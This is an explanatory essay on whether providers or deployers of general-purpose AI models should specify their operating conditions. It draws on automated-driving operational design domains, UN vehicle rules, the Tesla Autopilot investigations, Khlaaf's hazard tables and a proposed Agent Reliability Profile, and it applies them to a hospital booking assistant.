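# Who must specify the operating conditions under which a general-purpose model is trustworthy

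## Operational design domains in automated driving

An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which an automated driving system is designed to operate, such as road type, speed and weather. The maker specifies the ODD while designing the vehicle, and testers and regulators then judge the vehicle against it. General-purpose AI models, also called foundation models, have no settled equivalent. They learn from broad data and can take on many tasks that their makers did not choose in advance. The companies that train them usually supply them without stating the conditions under which a user can trust the output. People disagree about whether the company that trains the model, the organisation that deploys it, or both should specify these conditions, and some doubt that anyone can.

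Suppose a hospital wants to reduce the workload of its telephone desk. It pays for access to a general-purpose language model, connects the model to its booking calendar, and puts an appointment assistant on its website. The company that trained the model and made it available is the provider. The hospital is the deployer, the organisation that uses a model in a product or process. The provider knows how it trained the model and what it tested, but it doesn't know the hospital's patients. The hospital does, but it can see very little of how the model works.

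For a language model, operating conditions fall into seven types. The hospital's version might look like this:

| Operating condition | What the hospital planned for | What may arrive anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Input language | English and Spanish | A message in Tigrinya |
| Input length | A few sentences | A pasted twelve-page discharge letter |
| Number of turns | Fewer than ten exchanges | A conversation that lasts an hour |
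| Kind of user | Adult patients | A child, or someone in acute distress |
| Subject or task | Booking, moving and cancelling visits | A question about stopping a blood thinner before surgery |
| Tools and authority granted | Reading and changing the patient's own bookings | A request to cancel somebody else's |
| Model version or modification | The version the hospital tested | A newer version that the provider has switched on |

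Most of these have an equivalent on the road, but subject or task does not. An automated driving system has a single task, which engineers call the dynamic driving task. It steers, brakes and accelerates while monitoring and responding to its surroundings. Its ODD only has to describe where and when the system can do this. The hospital has bought a model that will attempt almost anything a patient types. The safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf nonetheless proposed in 2023 to apply the ODD to AI systems, and whether that works depends a good deal on what an ODD does for a car.

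### What an ODD is for

The usual definition of an operational design domain (ODD) comes from J3016, a standard vocabulary for driving automation published by the engineering body SAE International. AVSC (2020), a best-practice guide from an industry group, the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, reproduces the wording of the 2018 edition. An ODD consists of the operating conditions under which a driving automation system, or one feature of it, is "specifically designed to function". The definition gives examples of these conditions, such as limits of environment, geography and time of day, and the presence or absence of particular traffic or road features.

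A small ODD for a motorway feature could limit its use to motorways with a central barrier, speeds up to 95 km/h, dry weather or light rain, and the hours between sunrise and sunset. All four conditions have to hold at once, so a car doing 80 km/h on a dry motorway at midnight is outside the ODD, even if the driving is easy.

A statement of operating conditions serves four purposes. It informs people of the conditions, determines what the maker must test, defines the limits for the system to detect, and sets when the fallback begins, which is whatever the system does when it leaves those conditions.

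Explaining an operational design domain (ODD) to people takes work. AVSC's steps are to identify the road network, characterise it, find the operational constraints within it, and then write a narrative that customers, regulators and road operators can follow. The resulting description is never complete. *Evaluation of Remote Driver Performance in Urban Environment Operational Design Domains* (2025) notes that the range of possible conditions is so wide that ODD definitions often rely on simplifications. A critic who objects that no list could capture everything a patient might type into a language model is therefore asking for more than car makers deliver. It is more useful to compare such a list with a simplified boundary that still helps.

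The ODD limits the conditions that testers must cover, so they can finish testing whether the car is safe. The maker of the motorway feature has to test it in light rain, at 95 km/h, at dusk, and in combinations of these. The maker does not have to show that the car drives well in snow, but does have to show what happens when snow starts to fall, so tests must go up to the ODD's limits and slightly beyond them.

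According to *Automated vehicles* (2026), an automated driving system has to recognise the limits of its ODD as well as drive within them. The limits must therefore also be worded in terms the system can detect. A car can use a clock to tell whether the sun has set and a map to tell the road type, but "conditions in which the cameras work well" would be useless as a limit unless the car had some way to measure that. The hospital faces the same problem. Software can identify the language of a message quite easily, but recognising that the person writing is fourteen, or frightened, is much harder.

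*From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) describes a shift from treating the ODD as a static description at deployment to using it for monitoring on the road. A vehicle can then detect that it is approaching a limit and reduce what it does, for example by slowing down or no longer changing lanes, before its driving becomes unsafe. The paper also cites findings that when and how a vehicle stops affect safety. Braking to a halt in the middle lane, for example, is a poor fallback, so a fallback needs its own design and tests.

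### How the fallback changes with the level of automation

J3016 sorts vehicles into six levels, from 0 (no sustained automation) to 5. The middle levels differ largely in who has to act when something goes wrong, such as when the light rain turns into a downpour while the motorway feature is in use.

At Level 2, the system steers and controls speed, but the driver is supposed to watch the road the whole time. When the rain comes, the driver has to notice the problem and take over, whether or not the car gives a warning. Under the UN rules for Level 2 systems, published on EUR-Lex (the European Union's law database), these systems support a driver "but do not replace" one. Only systems at Levels 3 to 5, by definition, manage every situation their makers can reasonably expect within the operational design domain (ODD) without further input from the driver.

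A Level 3 car lets the person behind the wheel stop watching the road. If a downpour takes the car outside the conditions its system was designed for, it prompts that person to take over and keeps driving in the meantime. This works only if the person is awake and able to respond. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, China's mandatory standard GB 44721:2026 requires a Level 3 system to carry out a minimum risk manoeuvre if the user fails to take over. The manoeuvre brings the car to a "minimal risk condition", a state in which the danger of a crash is lower, typically a stop in a safe place. The standard applies to new vehicle types from July 2027.

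At Level 4 the system handles the fallback alone, by pulling onto the hard shoulder or taking the next exit and parking, and passengers can sleep while it does so. At Level 5 the ODD is no longer a limit. The car can drive wherever and whenever a competent human could, which still excludes a flooded road. AVSC leaves Level 5 out of its guidance because there is no restricted domain to describe. A provider that offered a model as fit for any use by anyone would be making the equivalent of a Level 5 claim.

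The hospital can choose among similar arrangements. If a receptionist reads every reply before it goes out, the receptionist is the fallback, as at Level 2. If the assistant passes difficult conversations to the telephone desk, the arrangement resembles Level 3, and it fails overnight when the desk is empty. An assistant that could recognise the question about blood thinners, decline to answer it, give the number of an urgent-care line and leave the calendar unchanged would come closer to Level 4.

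### Who writes it

An automated vehicle's manufacturer specifies its ODD. AVSC calls the ODD "part and parcel" of a product's overall design and gives two reasons why outsiders cannot supply it. First, the limits depend on the technology, use case and business model, which the manufacturer chooses. Second, a third party cannot work out a vehicle's complete ODD by testing it, because there are too many combinations of conditions and each manufacturer's sensors and software respond to them differently. Authorities can impose particular limits, such as banning driverless operation in certain zones at certain hours, but they cannot specify the rest of the ODD.

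The guide is voluntary, and an industry consortium wrote it, so one would expect it to favour leaving the specification of operating conditions to industry. Still, its argument about testing from outside is good, and it applies at least as strongly to a hospital that has bought access to a model without ever seeing its training data.

The other argument is harder to apply to the hospital. AVSC had in mind Level 4 vehicles in managed fleets, where the company that develops the driving system often also runs the service, or works closely with the company that does. The developer therefore knows both the technology and the use. In the hospital's case, the provider chose the technology and the hospital chose the use case. If an ODD depends on both, as AVSC holds, neither party knows enough to write one alone.

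Countries also differ in who checks the manufacturer's work, though the manufacturer writes the operational design domain in either case. European authorities approve a vehicle type before it goes on sale, while the United States relies on manufacturers' voluntary self-assessment for automated driving, as *Automated vehicles* explains.

### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026 the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations voted for the first global rules on automated driving systems. The rules come in two parallel texts because two overlapping groups of countries have separate treaties on vehicle standards. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement whose parties include the EU, Japan and South Korea. It binds the countries that apply it, and they recognise one another's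 approvals. The global technical regulation, GTR No. 26, falls under a 1998 agreement whose parties include the United States, China and Canada, and is a template that each country can choose to write into its own law. Both texts cover systems at Level 3 and above.

Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) told the parties to the 1958 agreement that the text will count as adopted unless more than one-fifth of them object within six months, by the end of January 2027. That many objections would be surprising, because CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reported that the parties voting in June were unanimous.

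Under the rules, the manufacturer must describe the ODD. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis of the draft GTR by the law firm Sidley, lists what the description must cover: geographic limits, road type, road condition and speed limits, weather and lighting, and other road users and traffic. The manufacturer must also run an audited safety management system, monitor its vehicles in service, and report safety-relevant events to the authorities. The scheme centres on a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for its intended use and setting when measured against a competent and careful human driver.

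The texts set few numerical targets. A co-chair of the drafting group told the World Forum in March that they rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests, according to the session record in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). That choice makes the ODD more important, because a safety case has to address a stated set of conditions.

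Whether a system has been tested enough then depends on how well the tests cover the ODD. Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes the provisions. Foretellix sells software for measuring coverage, so it has a commercial interest in promoting them, but the quoted wording is specific. The manufacturer must explain how it selected test scenarios to give "reasonable coverage of the ODD and its boundaries". "Reasonable" is open to dispute, but the manufacturer must state the method, metrics and targets it used to decide what was reasonable. The scenarios must include ones where the system has to begin a fallback. Assessors look at simulation, track tests and road tests together, and they check conditions at and beyond the ODD's borders. A large number of test miles meets the requirement only if the manufacturer can show which parts of the ODD those miles covered.

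Draft guidance to accompany the rules, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), distinguishes the ODD from the area of operation. Moving a vehicle to a new city may require no change to the ODD if conditions there fall within the existing bounds and the manufacturer has considered them. However, the manufacturer must amend the safety case if traffic law or driving behaviour there differs from what it has shown the system can handle. Similarly, a hospital that copied its assistant to a second site could ask whether the patients and rules there are like the ones already tested.

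The UN process has also run into the problem of driving systems that vehicle makers buy from suppliers. In October 2026 the United Kingdom and its vehicle approval agency submitted a paper, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, on whether authorities could approve a driving system separately from the vehicle, as they already do with tyres, glazing and lights. A supplier could then obtain one approval and sell to several car makers, and authorities would avoid repeating the same assessment. But the paper notes that the requirements are hard to split, that a supplier might withhold information from the vehicle maker, and that legal responsibility could become unclear. It suggests flexible arrangements in which the parties share safety management duties and still validate the system in actual vehicles. The hospital and its provider are in a similar position, and regulators have not settled the question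 even for a product with one task.

At the same October session, Japan raised the issue of systems in which a single AI model does everything from perceiving the road to deciding what to do. Investigators struggle to see how such a model reaches a decision, to reproduce its behaviour and to find the root cause of an accident. Japan proposed identifying the issues before considering amendments.

### Tesla Autopilot: stating conditions without enforcing them

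A manufacturer can specify operating conditions and still sell a car whose software works outside them. The best-documented example is Tesla's Autopilot, a Level 2 system that the driver had to supervise at all times. Tesla designed its steering function, Autosteer, for controlled-access highways, which have entry and exit ramps and no cross traffic, but the software would also engage on other roads.

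On 7 May 2016 a Tesla Model S with Autopilot engaged hit a lorry crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, and the Tesla's driver died. In its 2017 report on the crash, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot order changes, found that the driver had relied too heavily on the automation and that the system's design had allowed this. The board recommended that Tesla and five other car makers add safeguards restricting such systems to the conditions they were designed for. It also asked the regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), to find a way to verify that manufacturers had done so.

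The hospital could make the same mistake by relying on a notice on its website that the assistant handles only appointments, which is like a warning in an owner's manual. The equivalent of the NTSB's recommendation would be software that intercepts the question about blood thinners before the model can answer it.

Tesla disagreed with the board, replying that ODD limits do not apply to a Level 2 system because the driver determines the acceptable operating environment. Tesla had a point, since a Level 2 driver is in charge and can see the road. But J3016 defines the ODD for any driving automation system, including Level 2, and Tesla was assuming that drivers will respect a limit the car does not enforce. In March 2019 a Tesla Model 3 on Autopilot struck a lorry crossing a highway in Delray Beach, Florida, in much the same way as at Williston, and again the driver died. In its 2020 report,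 the NTSB named Tesla's failure to limit the system to its design conditions as a contributing factor, along with NHTSA's failure to develop a method of checking manufacturers' safeguards.

NHTSA opened a defect investigation into Autopilot in August 2021, after a series of crashes into stopped emergency vehicles. By the time it closed the investigation in April 2024, it had identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a role. It concluded that Autopilot combined permissive operation with weak checks on driver attention, which left a gap between what drivers expected and what the system could do.

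Tesla had meanwhile recalled about two million vehicles in December 2023, without agreeing with the agency's analysis. The recall's software update made warnings more prominent, added checks on the driver when Autosteer was in use outside controlled-access highways, and suspended the feature for drivers who repeatedly failed to stay attentive. These changes strengthened driver supervision but did not confine Autosteer to the roads for which Tesla had designed it.

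In April 2024 NHTSA opened a further inquiry into whether the remedy was adequate, citing crashes in vehicles that had already received the update. It noted that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and that drivers could easily reverse that part. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned Tesla a third of the fault for a 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida, and assigned the rest to the driver. A Model S on Autopilot had run through a T-junction and killed a woman standing beside a parked car.

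## The view that the provider must state the conditions

Tesla had at least stated which roads Autosteer was for. The fullest argument that a general-purpose model needs an equivalent statement comes from safety engineering. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) proposed extending the operational design domain (ODD) from cars to AI systems in general. She had worked on safety audits of nuclear power plants and as a safety engineer at OpenAI, according to Weihe's interview *AI algorithms are unsuitable for safety-critical applications*. She wrote the paper for Trail of Bits, a security company, and reposted it as a preprint in June 2026. The company presented the paper alongside a new AI assurance service in *We need a new way to measure AI security*, so it had a commercial interest in persuading readers.

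Khlaaf addresses "those designing or deploying" a system and does not claim that the provider alone must write the ODD. The case for the provider adds two arguments to hers: the provider has information nobody else has, and car makers already do the equivalent job.

### Why an assessor needs a stated use

Khlaaf defines a hazard as a condition that can result in harm, and risk as the combination of a hazard's severity and its probability. Severity and probability both depend on what people use the model for. If a model gets one date in a thousand wrong, the mistake is a nuisance in a party invitation but a danger in a chemotherapy schedule. An assessor who doesn't know the use can't estimate either, and would have to assess every possible application separately. Khlaaf concludes that without an ODD the risk of a general model is "intractable" to evaluate, because it has too many possible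 applications. Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres reached a similar conclusion about artificial general intelligence in the abstract of a 2024 article. They argue that engineers can evaluate a system with a specific application but cannot properly test an undefined one for safety.

Checking that the model does what its maker intended would not be enough, because safety engineers also look for harm that a system causes while working exactly as specified. For example, a hospital's assistant might work as specified and still cancel a patient's appointment because someone else typed in that patient's name.

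Khlaaf compares the situation with type certification in aviation. A manufacturer submits a particular design, and the regulator assesses it against the airworthiness requirements for that kind of aircraft. There is no procedure for approving a "generic" vehicle. She infers that evaluators can assess a model for one task without first working out how to evaluate it for every conceivable task. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, use the same comparison to criticize general benchmarks. They argue that a military buyer can learn little from a model's score on puzzles about how it would perform in command and control.

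The airliner analogy is good evidence that someone must specify the use before anyone can assess the risk, but weaker evidence about who that should be. An airliner's shape largely determines what an airline can do with it, whereas a hospital can connect the same language model to a calendar, a pharmacy or a switchboard.

### From five categories to a hazard table

Khlaaf's ODD for AI has five categories. Application means the field of use, with 17 examples such as human health, law and finance. Users include everybody with a part in the system, from the patients who use it to the people who labelled the training data. Vector means the part of the system through which harm can arise or spread, such as the training data, a sensor or the user interface. Protected characteristics include race, age, disability and language. Assets are what the organisation has to protect, including data, computing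 power, staff and money.

The taxonomy is broader than a car's ODD, but it omits some operating conditions that matter for a language model, such as input length, number of turns and model version, although she encourages deployers to add categories. Some of its entries are also not conditions that software could monitor. The assistant can check which language a patient is writing in, but "training data" is not a condition it can leave during use. The taxonomy works best as a checklist for finding hazards, and someone would still have to turn the results into limits.

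To use it, assessors choose one application and one level of detail, such as the whole system or a single component. They go through every category and subcategory, look for hazards that arise where these interact, and record each hazard as a row in a table. They give each hazard a rating that combines severity, from 1 (catastrophic) to 4 (minor), with frequency, from A (frequent) to E (improbable). They then propose a mitigation, rate the hazard again, and repeat until no undesirable risk remains. The mitigations become safety requirements for the engineers.

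One of her worked entries is for a neural network that classifies skin cancers. The right-hand column below fills in the same fields for the hospital's assistant, as an illustration.

| Field | Skin-cancer classifier | Hospital assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard source | System design: model training | System design: requirements |
| Hazard | The training data represent some groups poorly | The model advises on medicines, though the hospital wants only bookings |
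| Trigger | Someone uses it on non-white skin | A patient moving an operation asks about stopping a blood thinner |
| Application | Human health | Human health |
| Users | End user | End user |
| Vector | Training data | User interface |
| Protected characteristic | Race | Health status |
| Assets | Data | None |
| Possible effect | A missed cancer | A stroke, or heavy bleeding in surgery |
| Risk rating | 2B | 1C or 1D |
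| Mitigation | Left blank | Intercept questions about medicines and give a nurse's number |

The classifier's hazard code, 2B, means a critical hazard that will probably occur. The 2023 paper attaches no decision to that code, but it builds on *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues, 2022), which classes 2B as unacceptable. That means stopping operations and fixing the fault immediately. The classifier's maker could collect more photographs of darker skin and retrain the classifier, or restrict the ODD to the skin tones it had tested.

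The hospital's entry is harder to finish. The severity is 1 because the patient could die. If the frequency is C (occasional), the rating is unacceptable and the hospital must switch the assistant off. If the frequency is D (remote), senior management may accept the risk.

### What only the provider knows

A dermatologist who tries the classifier on a few patients cannot tell which skin tones were missing from its training photographs, but its maker can check the photographs. The hospital has the same problem with a message in Tigrinya. Its staff can test a dozen sentences, but they cannot find out how much Tigrinya the model learned from or how well it performed in the provider's own tests. The provider also decides when to replace the model and knows beforehand what will change, while everything the hospital has learned by testing applies to the old version.

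A provider has already used this knowledge to make judgements about hazards, few of which an outside customer could have made. Khlaaf and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI at the time, analysed the hazards of Codex, the company's early model for writing code. They first tested what Codex could do, then used the results to estimate how probable each hazard was. They found that it struggled with tasks involving four or more interdependent variables. They also knew that its training had concentrated on four programming languages, and warned that it might be proficient only at the kinds of problem for which people use those languages. They rated the danger that Codex would help someone build a weapons system 1E, catastrophic but improbable, because it could manage only narrow tasks, but added that this risk might grow as the model advanced.

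Others have drawn the same conclusion about responsibility more generally. During the negotiations over the EU's AI Act, the Future of Life Institute (2023), a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, backed a proposal that assigned most responsibility to the builders of general-purpose systems. It added that the proposal would give small businesses the insight they need into the systems they use in their products. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a response to an international report on AI safety, argues that lay users can seldom foresee a malfunction, but developers can once they know how a model tends to fail. That rules out leaving the hospital's patients to state the conditions, but it doesn't settle whether the provider or the hospital should, because the response gives responsibility to those "developing or deploying" the system.

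The provider's information is also incomplete. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) proposes deriving an ODD from data, since experts find it increasingly difficult to write one by hand for a complex system. One promised advantage is that the ODD would reflect real operating conditions. The provider has the training and test data, but a hospital's telephone log is the best record of what its patients ask.

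### The comparison with Level 5

The second added argument is an analogy with car makers, who write the operational design domain (ODD) for the driving systems they sell, meaning the conditions in which those systems are designed to work. A provider that states no conditions invites customers to treat its model like a Level 5 car, whose ODD is unlimited, and to assume it is suitable for any use. On this argument, the provider should either defend that implied claim or narrow it.

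The provider could answer that leaving the conditions unstated does not imply that the model is trustworthy everywhere. It may expect customers to check everything the model produces, as drivers must supervise a Level 2 system such as Autopilot. But Level 2 systems also have an ODD, so making customers supervise the model does not remove the need to state its conditions. For example, a receptionist who reads every reply would still want to know that the model is unreliable in Tigrinya.

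The precedent is weaker on a different point, because the provider may never hear that the hospital exists.

### Uses the provider cannot foresee

That ignorance matters because Khlaaf requires a separate risk assessment for each intended use of a general model. She also asks deployers to refine the categories for their own field. Her comments to a US government agency, published as *Trail of Bits's Response to NTIA AI Accountability RFC*, go further. She describes how regulators in safety-critical industries license a technology on the basis of a safety case. The licensee must show that its use of the technology complies, and it carries out or commissions the assessments. In this example, the licensee would most naturally be the hospital.

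If a provider listed the likely uses in advance, the list would become outdated, because a general-purpose model would be used in domains that nobody had thought of. In testimony to Canadian legislators recorded by openparliament.ca, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield made this argument about laws that single out particular domains.

Knowing the use in advance may not be enough either. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* describes a tool that the hospital software company Epic built to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in internal validation but missed two-thirds of sepsis cases when hospitals used it. Epic designed it for a single task and knew its market well, advantages that the provider of a general-purpose model lacks.

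Defenders of this view can draw a good reply to the problem of unforeseen uses from the aviation analogy. A type certificate covers the design and conditions that the regulator assessed, and everything else is unapproved until someone assesses it. A provider could likewise assess the uses it advertises and treat all others as out of scope by default, so it would not need to foresee them. This would make the model harder to sell, because customers buy a general-purpose model partly for uses that its maker never considered, and a strict default would exclude most of those.

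### Estimating how likely each hazard is

Khlaaf places the likelihood of a hazard "beyond the scope of this paper". The design of a machine-learning model determines how it learns but not what it learns, she argues, so engineers cannot work out its failure rate from the design. She calls for new methods that draw on fields from machine learning to social science. Until those exist, the likelihood letter in a rating like 2B is a judgement.

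The hospital's entry shows how much depends on that letter. For the patient to come to harm, four things have to happen: the patient asks about medicines, the model answers instead of declining, the answer is wrong, and the patient acts on it. Suppose that 1 conversation in 100 includes such a question, the model answers half of them, 1 answer in 50 is wrong, and 1 patient in 5 acts on a wrong answer. Then

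$$0.01 \times 0.5 \times 0.02 \times 0.2 = 0.00002,$$

or 1 conversation in 50,000. With 5,000 conversations a month, the hospital would harm a patient about once every ten months.

It isn't clear which letter this hazard should get. Khlaaf describes "occasional" as a probability between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10, or as something that "will occur several times". The hazard's probability per conversation is far below that range, but over five years it would harm about six patients, which counts as several. Whether the hospital must switch the assistant off therefore depends on whether the hazard is counted per conversation or over five years.

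The provider can measure how often its model answers questions about medicines and how often those answers are wrong. Only the hospital can count how often its patients ask such questions, and neither knows how many patients will act on the answers.

Conventional safety engineering is stricter. Khlaaf and Myers West reproduce a scale of four safety integrity levels, the third of which allows a safety function to fail between 0.01% and 0.1% of the times it has to act. To show with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below 0.1%, a tester needs about 3,000 independent trials without a failure. The provider could run 3,000 questions in an afternoon, but the result would apply to the hospital only if the questions resembled the ones its patients send.

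A defender of this view can reply that rough estimates are still useful and that the provider can make better ones than anyone else, as OpenAI's staff did for Codex. This reply holds for estimates of the model's behaviour but is much less convincing for estimates of how patients will behave.

### Stating what was tested

In the most promising version of this view, the provider would only have to state the conditions under which it had tested the model and report the results, leaving the list of permitted uses to others.

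Aviation has a precedent in the rules for engines, although Khlaaf does not use it. An engine maker doesn't fly the aircraft, but an applicant for a US engine type certificate must describe the engine's operating characteristics and propose its operating limitations, under the Code of Federal Regulations (2014). The applicant must also prepare a manual on installing and operating the engine for the regulator and the owner, under the engine standards in the Code of Federal Regulations (2006). The limitations become part of the certificate, under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Type certificate* section, and the aircraft maker can compare them with its planned aircraft.

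A similar statement for the hospital's model might report tests on one named version, in English and Spanish, with adults, in conversations of up to 20 exchanges and messages of up to 1,000 words. It would give the error rates and say that nobody had tested the model with children. The hospital could then see that a twelve-page discharge letter was outside the tested range. The provider could write this statement without knowing about the hospital.

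The range of subject matter remains the difficulty. An engine has one function, so its maker can describe its performance with a few measurements. *Are there lessons from high reliability engineering for AGI* explains that the author's old firm knew exactly what a subsystem had to output, how often and how precisely, as long as its surroundings stayed within given limits, whereas nobody could write that specification for a hypothetical general intelligence. Today's models pose a milder form of the problem. The hospital can't infer how well a model answers questions about blood thinners from its error rate for moving appointments, so the provider would have to report results task by task, and patients would still ask many questions that its tests hadn't covered.

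The defender can accept this, since a car's ODD is incomplete too. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) says that tests of a car have to cover the essential scenarios within its design, not every conceivable one. A provider that has not tested advice on medicines can say so, and the hospital then knows that it must test the model itself or block such questions.

Even this modest version needs someone other than the provider to judge whether the tested performance is good enough. In aviation, an engine maker only proposes an engine's operating limitations, and the regulator can refuse them. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that technologists should measure risks and that society, through legislatures and regulators, should decide which are tolerable. Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, allows that a business may decide for itself where the potential harm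 is low. In a September 2026 opinion article for *Nature*, she complained that AI companies, unlike airlines and banks, face no independent oversight.

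## The view that the deployer must state the conditions

On this view, the deployer must state the operating conditions because harm comes from a configured system, and only the deployer knows that system's users, data, tools and permissions. Even a provider that tests its model thoroughly doesn't know what a hospital, for example, will connect it to.

*Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) describes a trial of an AI agent (a model that can act through software tools) at a Vietnamese bank. The agent screened new customers in shadow mode, without affecting real decisions. It missed two matches with a UN sanctions list, and a simulation then exposed a misconfigured rule that stripped the accents from Vietnamese names. Tests of the underlying model would not have found this fault, because it lay in the configuration around the model. Vietnamese law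 makes the bank, not the vendor, liable for a missed match.

Permissions matter as much as data. A mix-up misleads a patient if the hospital's assistant can only display appointments, but if it can also cancel them, the patient could lose a place on an operating list. Good performance on one task also doesn't reliably carry over to another. Researchers at Princeton found that an agent that is reliable at open-ended reasoning may struggle with structured customer service.

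Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue more generally that most questions about safety have no answer until somebody specifies a context. In one of their examples, a phishing email about an urgent deadline can look just like an honest one, because the harm lies in the linked web page, which the model never sees. A model could therefore reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all.

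However, their essay is mainly about misuse, and they consider the argument weaker for other failures. They accept that studying the model makes sense where people rely too heavily on flawed medical advice, and the hospital's question about blood thinners is such a case. *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024), a reply to the essay, holds that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its setting. The case for having the deployer state the conditions is therefore strong for permissions, data and users, but weaker for how often the model gives wrong answers.

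### The Agent Reliability Profile

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a September 2026 working draft by Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, proposes the most developed version of this view, the Agent Reliability Profile. Hsu, a former Acting Comptroller of the Currency (a US banking regulator), co-chairs a working group at MLCommons, a non-profit consortium that builds AI benchmarks. The draft argues that bank regulators lack a shared vocabulary for the risks of agents, and that SR 26-2, US guidance on model risk, made this worse by leaving agents out.

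A Profile covers one deployment: a particular model version with its surrounding software, tools, credentials, environment and accountable owner. In it the deployer makes a "bounded claim" that the system works reliably within a stated boundary and claims nothing beyond it. For a deployment D, the boundary is

$$S(D) = (T, O, A^+, A^-, C).$$

T is the autonomy tier, which records how much the agent does alone and who provides the fallback. A T0 agent only reads or suggests, and a T1 agent helps with one action at a time when a person asks. At T2 the agent carries out a multi-step task, but a person approves every material action. At T3 it handles the whole task and asks for help when it is uncertain. At T4 it works without approval, while software blocks anything outside its limits and a tested safe state is the fallback. If nobody has specified the limits or the fallback, the agent is "unprofiled".

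The tier depends on what people do in practice. If the logs show a reviewer approving everything by reflex, the agent counts as T3 even though its settings require approval. Testers can check this by inserting harmless but wrong proposals and counting how many the reviewer catches.

O is the operational design domain (ODD), which here means the use case, data, customer population, jurisdiction and cost of failure. Hsu and colleagues list 52 candidate use cases in finance and expect the list to grow. Tests have to show that the agent recognises a request outside the ODD and then stops, refuses or passes it on. The description doesn't cover input language or length, so the hospital would have to add those itself.

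A⁺ and A⁻ are the actions that the deployer permits and prohibits. The deployer picks them from twelve classes, ranked largely by how hard an action is to undo, from reading a record to creating further agents. Hsu and colleagues add these lists, which a car's ODD lacks, because an agent can do many more kinds of things than a car can.

C is the control envelope, the set of safeguards around the agent, such as restricted credentials, approval steps, spending caps and logs. The Profile records which safeguards exist and whether they work, but the institution and its regulators decide whether they are enough.

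Each element can turn out to be false. An agent may keep operating after leaving its ODD, hold permissions wider than A⁺, or lack a control that the documents describe. A Profile also has "floors", which are pass-or-fail conditions that a good average elsewhere cannot offset.

### A bank's alert checker and the hospital's assistant

The middle column below is a condensed version of one of the draft's two worked examples, an agent that sorts through alerts about suspicious retail transactions. The right-hand column is an illustrative sketch of a Profile for the hospital.

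| Element | Bank's alert checker | Hospital's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| T | T2: an analyst approves every decision on a case | T3: it completes bookings alone and passes uncertain cases to the telephone desk |
| O | Retail alerts about structuring and rapid movement of funds | Adult patients at one hospital, in English or Spanish, for up to ten exchanges while the desk is open |
| A⁺ | Read case data, analyse, draft a narrative, recommend a decision | Read, make, move and cancel the patient's own bookings, and reply to the patient |
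| A⁻ | Close a case, file a report with the regulator, freeze an account, contact anyone outside | Open another patient's bookings, read or change medical records, contact third parties |
| C | Analyst approval, read-only access to customer data, a record that preserves the evidence | Access tied to the patient's login, a filter for medical questions, full logs |
| Floors | No attempt at a prohibited decision, filing or customer contact; no invented facts | No attempt to open another patient's bookings; no advice on medicines |
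| Out of scope | Sanctions evasion, terrorist financing, other jurisdictions | Children, emergencies, other languages, nights |
| Validity | One month, or until a material change | The same |

Structuring means splitting cash deposits so that each stays below the amount a bank must report. Suppose an alert concerns a customer who has made nine deposits just under that amount. The agent reads the account history, compares it with the bank's guidance, drafts an explanation and recommends what to do. The analyst then decides. If the case turns out to involve sanctions evasion, the claim does not cover it and the agent should stop. If the bank later drops the analyst's approval to save time, the Profile no longer applies.

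The hospital's version is harder to write. Its assistant writes to a patient in every exchange, while the bank's agent never contacts a customer. Hsu and colleagues class such messages as hard to reverse. Cancelling an appointment can also be hard to reverse because another patient may take the slot within minutes, although it resembles the ordinary changes to internal records that they class as reversible.

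The blood-thinner question is even harder to handle. The hospital can use the calendar software to block access to other patients' bookings. But advice about a blood thinner is a text reply, just like a booking confirmation, so no permission setting can block one and allow the other. The hospital has to rely on the filter, or on the model itself, to recognise that the question is out of scope.

### Levels of evidence and expiry

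The same claim can rest on three levels of evidence. For a Level 1 or "Asserted" Profile, the institution compiles its own documents and settings, a named owner signs the result, and nobody runs the agent. At Level 2, "Validated", the institution tests the agent in its own environment. At Level 3, "Verified", a qualified independent assessor runs those tests. Autonomy tier, ODD, actions and controls each get their own level, and the headline is the lowest of the four:

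$$L_{\text{headline}} = \min\{L_T, L_O, L_A, L_C\}.$$

If an outside assessor had verified the assistant's calendar permissions but the hospital had only asserted its ODD, the headline would be Level 1.

A Profile expires on a set date, or earlier if an event on its invalidation list occurs. Changes that ordinarily void it include a new ODD, a more consequential class of action, the loss of a critical control, a new owner, and a change to the model or its surrounding software that could alter the tested behaviour. The hospital would need a new Profile to extend the assistant to children, even if the software stayed the same.

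### Platforms with no fixed domain

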